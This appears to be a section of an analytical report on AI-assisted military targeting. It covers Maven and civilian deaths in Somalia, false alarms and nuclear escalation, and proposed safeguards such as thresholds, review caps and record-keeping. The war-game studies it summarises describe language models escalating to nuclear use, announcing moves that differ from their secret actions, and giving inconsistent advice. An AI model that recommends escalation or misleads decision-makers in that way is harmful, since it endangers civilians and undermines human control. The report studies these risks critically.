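The strike rate in Iran also fell while Maven was available. Bateman and Manson report that US forces had hit about 6,000 targets after ten days. After 1,000 strikes on the first day, the rate averaged about 560 a day until the tenth day, then about 230 a day until the total reached 11,000 on the 32nd. Maven could reportedly produce thousands of targets a day throughout, so something else was limiting the rate by then, perhaps munitions, orders or a lack of targets worth striking. Without AI the rate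 might have fallen sooner, but nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much sooner.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to measure the effect of AI on civilian deaths concerns Somalia, where the United States has fought the armed group al-Shabaab for years, mostly from the air. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017 with the two years after. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last two rows are calculated from those counts.

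| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Deaths if the earlier rate had continued | 25 | 60 |

The minimum death toll rose by 54. At the old rate of deaths per strike, the additional strikes would have caused about 35 of those deaths, and the increase in that rate accounts for the other 19. To keep the toll at 25 with 153 strikes, US forces would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58 percent from the old rate.

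Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the summary of its reply contains no figures.

The increase in the number of strikes, from 64 to 153, is far too large to be due to chance. The increase in risk per strike, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), is less certain. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that wide would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

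Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a few attacks can account for most of the total. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon has acknowledged that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians. That is more than the minimum civilian death toll for all 217 strikes in the Somalia comparison.

### Looser rules came first

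On 30 March 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, President Trump changed the rules for Somalia by declaring part of the country an "area of active hostilities". According to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), US forces had until then needed "near certainty" that a lawful target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. Afterwards they reportedly needed only reasonable certainty that someone belonged to an armed group, and could accept civilian deaths within the limits of the law of war. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

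These changes would probably raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, with or without AI. Their timing also fits the increase better than Maven's does. In the next table, the 2016 figure is New America's count, as given in Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019). The last row comes from New America's *The U.S. Counterterrorism Air War in Somalia Hits All-Time Strike Peak* (2019), and the other figures come from Amnesty International's *USA/Somalia*. The numbers are lower than Airwars' partly because Airwars also counts alleged strikes that the United States has not declared.

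| Period | Strikes | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13 | 1.1 |
| April to December 2017, after the rules changed | 34 | 3.8 |
| 2018, the first full year with Maven | 47 | 3.9 |
| January and February 2019 | 24 | 12 |
| March to 20 August 2019 | 26 | 4.6 |

The monthly rate more than tripled after the rule change and then barely changed in Maven's first year. Early in that year, analysts had largely stopped using the software. The burst in early 2019 came more than a year after Maven arrived and soon faded, so it looks more like a temporary offensive than a lasting change in how analysts found targets. Maven may have supplied some of the targets for that burst.

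The two-year comparison hides this because its "before" period mixes about 16 months of strict rules with eight months of loose ones. A fairer test of Maven would start in April 2017, but those eight months contain too few strikes to estimate the risk per strike with much confidence.

US forces also misidentified people without Maven. On 12 November 2017, about a month before Maven arrived, an air strike near the village of Darusalaam killed three men camping beside a road. Amnesty International found that they were farmers who had been irrigating their land late into the night, as is common there. US Africa Command said that civilian casualties did "not appear likely", citing intelligence it could not disclose.

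Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations in Africa until June 2017, told Amnesty International that under the new rules a person could become a target because of age, sex, location and closeness to al-Shabaab. Africa Command denied that these were its standards. If Bolduc was right, a detector that correctly identified adult men near al-Shabaab members would have produced many more targets, and the civilians among them would have been targeted because of the rules.

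The pattern recurred in 2025, when Trump lifted restrictions again. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US forces carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, more than under Bush, Obama and Biden combined. Strikes under Biden therefore averaged fewer than 31 a year, below the total for 2018, although Maven was spreading through the military for much of his term. The fighting on the ground also changed, so this is only a rough comparison, but the number of strikes in Somalia has tracked restrictions on strikes much more closely than it has tracked Maven's spread.

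### Disputed death counts

The figures for civilian deaths are less reliable than those for strikes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in the first half of 2019, Africa Command's internal records listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The United States acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for that year. New America wrote in August 2019 that reports had not identified any either.

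It is also hard to tell who carried out a strike. A UN analysis cited by Horn Diplomat counted 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 and described only 14 as supported by the United States. Those dates cover most of Shabibi's earlier period, for which Airwars lists 64 alleged US strikes. Airwars' totals depend on how strictly it attributes strikes. Its *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The minimum for the four years in Shabibi's comparison is higher, at 104, because that count includes strikes that are only alleged.

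A change in monitoring could also have affected the trend. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism collected most of the data until Airwars took over in spring 2019, partway through the later period. Airwars then spent nine months reviewing the older events by its own standards, which should have reduced the problem, but witnesses to a 2016 strike would have been harder to interview in 2019 than witnesses to a recent one.

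The Somalia analysis therefore doesn't show that Maven increased civilian deaths, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it does. He calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. This lack of disclosure also weakens his finding that there is no evidence of a benefit, since Maven could have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. But it did not prevent enough deaths to offset those the rules caused, and people who say that it protects civilians should be able to identify a place where it has.

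### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that she also said there had been "more opportunities to target in the last 60 to 90 days". That could mean that Maven was finding more targets, or that attacks by Iranian-backed militias had given the United States more reasons to strike.

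One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. According to Airwars, if Maven helped select that car, his would be the first civilian death any military has acknowledged from an AI-assisted strike.

A Central Command spokesperson first told Airwars that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". The command then said it had no way of knowing whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described. If the command can't match the strike to Moore's list, the investigation may have found no indication of AI only because nobody recorded its use.

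Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Officials therefore can't use the deaths recorded in those files to determine whether AI-assisted strikes were safer. Recording whether AI was used seems feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products, and the military could copy that label into the file for each strike.

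The record would also need to show what the software did. Al-Rawi's family describe him as a bystander, so he could have died even if Maven identified the car correctly. In that case, a better vehicle detector would not have saved him, though a system that looked for people near the target might have.

### Using AI to look for civilians

Such software is central to the best argument that AI could make war less deadly. Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation, has spent years studying how military operations harm civilians. Misidentification was behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and CNA (2018) gives examples. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

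Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, propose several tools to prevent such mistakes:

- an alert when someone walks into the area around a target while the crew is concentrating on the target itself
- a comparison between the image planners used to estimate civilian harm and the latest one, to reveal signs such as extra cars outside a building
- a warning that the vehicle a drone is following is no longer the one it started with
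- a detector for protected symbols such as the red cross, which Australian forces have already tried in field experiments

Better information about which car or room a fighter is in can also let a commander choose a smaller warhead that is less likely to kill people nearby. But Lewis and Ilachinski concede, much as Suchman argues, that precision does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for the enemy.

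Their best evidence that deliberate effort can reduce civilian harm comes from Afghanistan. After CNA analysed incidents there in 2009, commanders changed the guidance for air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and continued to fall. The rate of harm per operation also fell wherever analysts could measure it, so the improvement did not come only from fighting less. In January 2011, CNA's monthly monitoring showed that rates were rising for several types of operation, and they fell again after headquarters made changes.

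None of this involved AI. People studied past mistakes and commanders changed their orders. That supports the idea that armies can reduce harm when they try, but it is little evidence of what Maven does. The direct evidence for AI is mostly hypothetical. Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul and identified several tools that might have helped prevent it. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team went further and wrote that the ten civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Nobody has tested either claim by running such software on the Kabul footage and on comparable footage of real threats. The test would need both, because a program that classified every car as harmless would pass on the Kabul footage alone.

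AI targeting could greatly reduce civilian deaths per strike, but an increase in strikes could easily cancel out the benefit. If misidentification causes half of all civilian deaths and AI prevents a third of those mistakes, deaths per strike would fall by a sixth. A 20 percent rise in the number of strikes would then return total deaths to their original level. Even if AI eliminated misidentification, doubling the number of strikes would cancel out the gain, and strikes in Somalia more than doubled.

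Other causes of civilian harm would remain too. CNA (2024) groups the failures behind more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm into four types: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and failure to explore ways of reducing harm. An object detector could help with the second and perhaps the third, but it can't make a commander consider ways of reducing harm, such as waiting until a vehicle has left a village.

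Lewis and Ilachinski also acknowledged in 2022 that they saw no military seeking to field tools for their value in protecting civilians. Forces had bought precision weapons to hit targets more effectively, and any benefit to civilians was secondary. Maven's developers similarly trained it to find people, vehicles and weapons, so evidence that a civilian detector could save lives does not show that Maven has done so.

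### Records that could settle it

Testing whether AI targeting leads to more strikes and civilian deaths would require a record of every strike, including those that harmed nobody. Each record would show whether AI found or ranked the target, how long people reviewed it, which rules applied, what weapon the military used, and what investigators outside the unit later learned about the people killed. The military would also have to keep the recommendations that people rejected. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the software was adding targets or only finding the same ones sooner.

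The Pentagon may already hold some of the data for a better comparison than Somalia. Kraus reports that Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan, where US forces had been tracking civilian harm for years. Analysts could compare units that received Maven early with units still waiting for it, in the same months and under the same rules. If, for example, the share of strikes harming civilians fell from 12 to 9 percent in units with Maven and from 12 to 11 percent in those without it, the estimated effect of Maven would be a reduction of about two percentage points. Analysts could use the same method to test whether units with Maven carried out more strikes. The main risk is that the busiest units may have received Maven first, so analysts would need to check that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

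Such a study would need about 1,000 strikes in each group to detect a fall in harmful strikes from 14 to 10 percent with reasonable confidence. Shabibi had only 217 strikes in total. The Iran campaign, with some 13,000 targets, is easily big enough if its records show where AI was involved.

*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the beginning of December, but that it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

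## How false alarms and short deadlines could escalate a crisis between states

Most wrong flags endanger people near the marked location, but a wrong flag about another state's forces can endanger whole countries, because the officers who receive it may believe they are under attack. Their chance of catching the mistake depends largely on how long they can wait before responding.

### What a second alarm adds

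Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a rival launches a surprise attack on a given day. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of days without one. Over 10,000 days, it would raise an average of about 100 false alarms and one real one. Because attacks are so rare, the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 1 percent.

Alarms are 99 times as common during an attack as at other times, so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. The odds start at 1:9,999 and rise to 99:9,999 after one alarm. If a second, independent sensor also raises an alarm, they reach 9,801:9,999, or about a 50 percent chance. If the second sensor stays silent, the odds return to 1:9,999. Officers who can wait for that second reading will dismiss nearly all false alarms.

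In a crisis, leaders have reason to expect an attack even before an alarm sounds. The table compares an ordinary day with a crisis in which the chance of an attack before any alarm is one in 100.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 50% |
| One alarm, then silence from an independent sensor | 0.01% | 1% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99% |
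| Two alarms, if one false alarm in ten sets off both sensors | 8% | 90% |
| Two alarms from the same data | 1% | 50% |

A second alarm adds no evidence of an attack if it comes from the same data as the first. If even one false alarm in ten sets off both sensors, the chance of an attack when both go off on an ordinary day is 8 percent, compared with 50 percent if their false alarms were independent. A military could link its sensors' errors in this way without noticing, for example by using the same model to interpret its radar and satellite data.

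### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar, which could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, found nothing. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

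The five reported launches all came from one system. If Petrov had treated them as five independent alarms from the sensor in the example, he would have put the chance of a mistake at about one in a million. But they shared a cause, so together they were only slightly stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm.

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad in September 1983. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. If that tension made it reasonable to put the chance of an attack at one in 100 before any alarm, a single alarm would have raised it to 50 percent. Petrov relied on training and instinct, not a calculation, and later described his decision to treat the alarm as false as a guess, at best 50-50.

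Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would also have seen the radar data, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to starting a war. American missiles needed about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, which left time for radar data to show that the satellite warning was false. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, Petrov was also not under fire.

### When waiting looks more dangerous than attacking

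Leaders are under pressure to strike first if they fear that an attack would destroy the weapons they need to respond. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way or about to begin. Let L be the extra loss the state would suffer by waiting if the attack is real, and M the loss it would bring on itself by attacking mistakenly. Striking first has the lower expected cost when

p × L > (1 − p) × M

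This puts the threshold at M / (L + M), the same form as the threshold for flagging a suspected fighter. If M is 100 and L is 50, a leader who follows the formula strikes only when the probability exceeds 67 percent. If most of the state's weapons would survive an attack, for instance on submarines, L might be only 5, which would raise the threshold to 95 percent. These values are invented, and the formula leaves out any moral objection to striking first.

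In the crisis example, two independent alarms raise the probability to 99 percent, which exceeds both thresholds. Two alarms from the same data leave it at 50 percent, below both. A leader who treated these as independent would start a war that the formula does not support at the correct probability.

AI targeting can make waiting look riskier. A mobile missile launcher survives because the enemy can't find it in time. If a state believed that a rival's software could find its launchers within minutes, it would have more reason to fire them early, even if the belief were wrong.

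Faster attacks by one state also leave the other less time to decide. Suppose an attack takes 30 minutes to arrive and the defender needs 10 minutes to launch a response. That leaves 20 minutes for checking, which is enough if a second sensor reports after 15. If faster weapons cut the 30 minutes to 20, the defender has to decide five minutes before the second sensor reports. It may then act on a single alarm. The other state now has to worry that a malfunction could provoke a launch, which gives it a reason to strike first.

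This argument applies less directly to software like Maven than to faster missiles. AI speeds up analysis and planning, but ships and aircraft still take days or weeks to move into position, and a rival can watch them do so. The rival can therefore get more than a few seconds of warning, even when an official boasts that targeting takes seconds.

### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to sources cited in nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a repost of a CNN article, armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They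 found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with help from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

Many people repeated the report, but this added no evidence because they were all relying on the same analyst and chatbot. The late check worked because someone went back to the source. A ship takes days to cross an ocean, so there was probably time to check the source before anyone sent aircraft.

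*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the danger as a real doomsday scenario. Boarding the ship would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers, but whether it led to war would have depended on China's response. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Humans also controlled the operation against the ship, and they nearly went ahead because of a false report.

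### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them play governments in war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single model ran all eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs in each of three starting situations.

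In a simulation by Rivera and colleagues, all five language models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. In the neutral scenario, only 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but that was an average of more than one per run. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions. GPT-3.5 once justified a full nuclear attack by pointing to a rival's new nuclear weapons, which is first-strike logic. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and they had given some of the nations conflicting goals.

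That study had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams of national security experts (214 people) and three OpenAI models simulating such teams play the same game. In the game, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second round, the players had to plan what to do after an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

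GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more warlike. But GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. Describing all the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

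Some teams of human experts read that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others read that it was not, but this had no detectable effect on their decisions. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

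GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may become dangerous in another.

This is good evidence that how a crisis is framed can change a model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence about the effect of having too little time to check a warning. Payne's deadline was the final turn of the game, not a limit on how long a model could consider each move. A side that was losing near the end had little to gain from restraint, especially as the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

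The accidents in these games are closer to false alarms. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw only the more severe action and did not know it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents and objects that all of them increased the violence. This is a strong reason not to use the two wars as evidence of what GPT-5.2 was willing to do. The wars also ended those games immediately, so they don't show whether an explanation from GPT-5.2 would have calmed its opponent.

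### Are the models or the games to blame?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

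League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the games themselves lead AI players to escalate. Their AI players set their own goals and avoided war over a disputed border, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, which could equally explain why they escalated less than Payne's.

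Jensen and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, separate questions about 151 expert-written scenarios instead of a continuing game, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model selected the use of nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but the models selected threats to use them in 8 to 22 percent of answers. When a scenario added that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the rate of nuclear threats and use rose by four to eight percentage points for three models.

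These low rates don't contradict Payne's, because the models did not face an opponent who kept escalating. The study also had no human answers for comparison, and the models could not ask for more information, which is the most useful thing a leader can do after a single uncertain alarm.

### From war games to targeting software

A model's aggression in a war game doesn't show that a targeting system would flag too many missile launchers. The model in the game plays a president and decides whether to threaten or attack another country, while a targeting system estimates whether an object is a launcher and has no rival to defeat or territory to win. Even a targeting system with no tendency to escalate could start a crisis by mistaking a lorry for a launcher. Researchers would have to test the system on images of lorries to find out how often it makes that mistake.

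The games are more relevant to language models that summarise intelligence or draft options for a commander, as the models in Maven reportedly do. Their advice can vary for no good reason, and an officer who asked only once would not notice. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

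*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models received the same history of rising conflict and chose the last move, with only the language changing. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Launching the weapons would have won the game outright, so the test measures how language affects a model's restraint more than how the model would behave in a real crisis.

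Asking a model the same question again can show that its advice is unstable, but a matching answer does not independently confirm a threat. Both answers come from the same model and data, so they may contain the same mistake.

### How AI could make false alarms less dangerous

AI could also give leaders better warnings and more time. Early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. If AI cut the sensor's false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 percent and the sensor still detected 99 percent of attacks, two independent alarms on an ordinary day would mean a 99 percent chance of attack instead of 50 percent, so leaders would have less need to guess.

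Faster processing would help too. In the example where the defender has 20 minutes for checking, a second sensor that reports after five minutes instead of 15 would leave 15 minutes to discuss the result rather than five. It is hard to know whether AI would perform this well in practice, because developers have no recordings of a real surprise nuclear attack to train or test it on and have to rely on simulations and missile tests.

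Renic discusses a more hopeful argument by Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who think that combining AI analysis with human empathy could help leaders understand a rival's fears and avoid a spiral of escalation. Renic thinks governments need to deliberately leave some slack in their decision-making so that people have room to weigh political and moral questions. The two ideas are compatible if governments use the time that AI saves for deliberation. In contrast, Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI to speed up escalation and flood leaders with information.

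Uncrewed aircraft may reduce the risk of escalation. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that military officers in war games retaliated less strongly for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

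But states may send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot. If drones halved the chance that an incident led to retaliation but tripled the number of incidents, there would be 50 percent more retaliation overall. Drones can also do things that nobody ordered. Hehir describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. If that happened beside a rival's warship, the warship's captain would have to decide within those three minutes whether it was an attack. The restraint Lin-Greenberg found also depends on only a machine being lost. If a drone killed a rival's sailors by mistake, their government would have deaths to respond to.

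## What changes to systems, staffing and rules could achieve

Few of the remedies for over-flagging, rushed review and deference need new technology. An army could write down its thresholds, put expiry dates on old intelligence, hire more reviewers and keep better records. But hardly anyone has tested these measures in a working targeting cell. Commanders also have reasons to resist them, because most slow targeting down or expose mistakes.

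### Fewer and better flags

The easiest remedy for over-flagging is to keep a written record of the threshold, with the date, the definition of a fighter in use and the name of the officer who approved it. Officers using Lavender reportedly lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short. They might have done so less readily if someone had had to sign for the change and give a reason. An army that doesn't want to publish the threshold can show it privately to an inspector or a legislative committee.

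Even when the threshold is recorded, officers need to sample the flags and check how many are correct, because a score of 90 may pick out quite different people after developers retrain a model. The sample should concentrate on the names that a change has added. In the earlier example of a lowered threshold, a sample of the whole list would show that about 76 percent of the flags were correct. A sample of 200 of the 17,000 new names would show about 60 percent, give or take seven points, and the commander needs that second figure before attacking any of the people added.

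Militaries should also measure precision separately for each place and period. Maven's accuracy drops to less than half its overall level in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times. If a system produces 9,000 flags in open desert, of which 95 percent are correct, and 1,000 in a city, of which 40 percent are correct, its overall precision is just under 90 percent. An officer in the city who relies on that figure will expect about 100 of the 1,000 flags there to be wrong, when 600 are.

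Someone has to check a sample of flags in each place to produce these figures. At two hours per flag, checking 200 flags a month in each of ten places would occupy about 25 full-time staff. The figures are useless if the checkers rely only on the data that produced the flag, or if they count everyone killed in a strike as an enemy. The checkers should have independent evidence and should not report to the commander whose targets they grade.

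Expiry dates on site records would deal with errors like the one at Minab, which no threshold could have prevented. Once a record expired, planners could not put the site into a strike plan until someone had looked at a recent image. Even a five-year limit would have required at least one check between 2017, when the school's play area was visible in satellite images, and the war. If a database held 20,000 sites and each check took half an hour, checking every site once a year would take five or six analysts.

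This remedy fails if a hurried analyst renews a record without checking it, because the new date makes the old error look recently confirmed. The software should display the age of the newest evidence instead of the date of the last approval. Analysts also need a way to suspend a site in the official database when they doubt it. At Minab, one analyst's note sat in a separate tool for years. A rule that any recorded doubt blocks a strike until someone resolves it would probably have saved the school, though resolving mistaken doubts would take some time.

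Developers can also train software to look for signs of civilian use. Suppose planners have 1,000 buildings on a target list, 50 of which are civilian. The software correctly flags 80 percent of the civilian buildings and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. Analysts then have 135 flagged buildings to examine, 40 of them civilian, while ten civilian buildings remain unflagged. Those ten may be in more danger than before if reviewers treat the lack of a flag as clearance to strike.

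The alerts are useful only if someone has time to examine them. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team has shrunk from ten people to one. At two hours each, 135 alerts would take ten people less than three ten-hour days, but would take one person 27 days. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. These officials believed in the programme, and their view is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

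### A limit on the queue

A system could cap recommendations at the number reviewers can verify by releasing a new target to each reviewer only after they have finished checking the last one. It would keep the remaining targets hidden until a reviewer is free.

A cap on targets would work against the purpose for which armies buy these systems. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that forces deploy them mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. British forces presented Project ASGARD, a digital targeting system they tested in Estonia in 2025, as a way to cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes. A commander under a cap will have a shorter target list than a rival service or an ally, and will have to explain why.

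A cap on how many targets reviewers see makes the ranking of targets more important, because the ranking determines which ones reach them. A commander can also comply with the cap on paper by redefining "verified" so that each check takes less time.

For that reason, a cap needs a minimum standard of review alongside it. A minimum time is a poor standard, because an officer can open the file and wait. A better standard would require a recent, dated image, a finding on who uses the building now, and an estimate of how many people are nearby. The list could be much shorter for a mobile launcher in an open field.

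Supervisors could plant errors to measure whether the reviews work. Airport security does something similar, using software that inserts fake weapon images into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. If 50 false targets were planted among 1,000 real recommendations and reviewers approved 15 of the false ones, they would be missing about 30 percent of errors. The planted targets would add 5 percent to the workload, and the software would need a reliable safeguard to remove them before they reached a pilot. Planted errors might also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the reviewers look better than they are.

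### A judgement before the machine's answer

Reviewers might defer less if they judged a target before seeing the software's answer. The drone experiments suggest that this is not enough, since participants answered first and most still switched when the robot disagreed. An army would gain more by recording the reviewer's first answer and sending every disagreement to another person, who must obtain new evidence.

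Suppose a reviewer working alone is right about 80 percent of sites, the software is right about 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their answers will match on 74 percent of sites, and only 2.7 percent of those matching answers will be wrong. The other 26 percent of sites will need another check, which is 260 a day if the software makes 1,000 recommendations a day. More of the matching answers will be wrong if the reviewer and the software rely on the same old record, because they will often make the same mistake.

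It is hard to keep the reviewer's judgement independent. The reviewer has to know which building to examine, and its presence in the queue already suggests that the software flagged it. Supervisors could mix in buildings that the software had not flagged, but busy officers may see that as deliberate waste.

Armies can also require evidence from a separate source. The Israeli military did this with Lavender, then reportedly halved the requirement when the war began, so the commanders bound by such a rule should not be free to weaken it. Reviewers should record where each piece of evidence came from. Otherwise, two reports that seem independent may repeat one analyst's mistake, as the reports about the Chinese ship did.

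Training may help too. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as young civilians, though the study could not show that training caused the difference. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had learned to recognise threats but not false alarms. Targeting staff could practise on real cases in which the software was wrong, and later learn what happened to the targets they approved. They would need to repeat the practice after major software updates, because experience with one version may not carry over to the next.

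### Records and investigations

An army that doesn't know which flags were wrong can't tell whether any of these remedies works. According to Airwars, the US military first publicly linked AI to individual strikes in Central Command's statement about the February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria. But the command could not later say whether the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was one of those linked to AI.

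Investigators need to know whether the software found the target, ranked it or only matched it with a weapon, what evidence it displayed, and what the reviewer changed. Recording only whether AI was used would not be enough. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, Brian Hudson writes that Maven was used in almost all of the American strikes in Iran. If that is right, nearly every file would be marked "AI used".

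Armies should also record near misses, because they are more common than disasters and the people involved survive to explain them. Officers will report few of them if an honest report can end their careers. Civil aviation reduces this problem by giving some protection to pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. Armies could similarly protect officers who report honest errors, while still punishing recklessness.

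Investigation findings also have to reach commands beyond the one that made the mistake. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the site of the Minab school. The Pentagon assigned its inquiry to a general outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. They say Central Command has held on to it since. Other commands may be working from records just as old, and they can't learn from the inquiry until its findings are shared with them.

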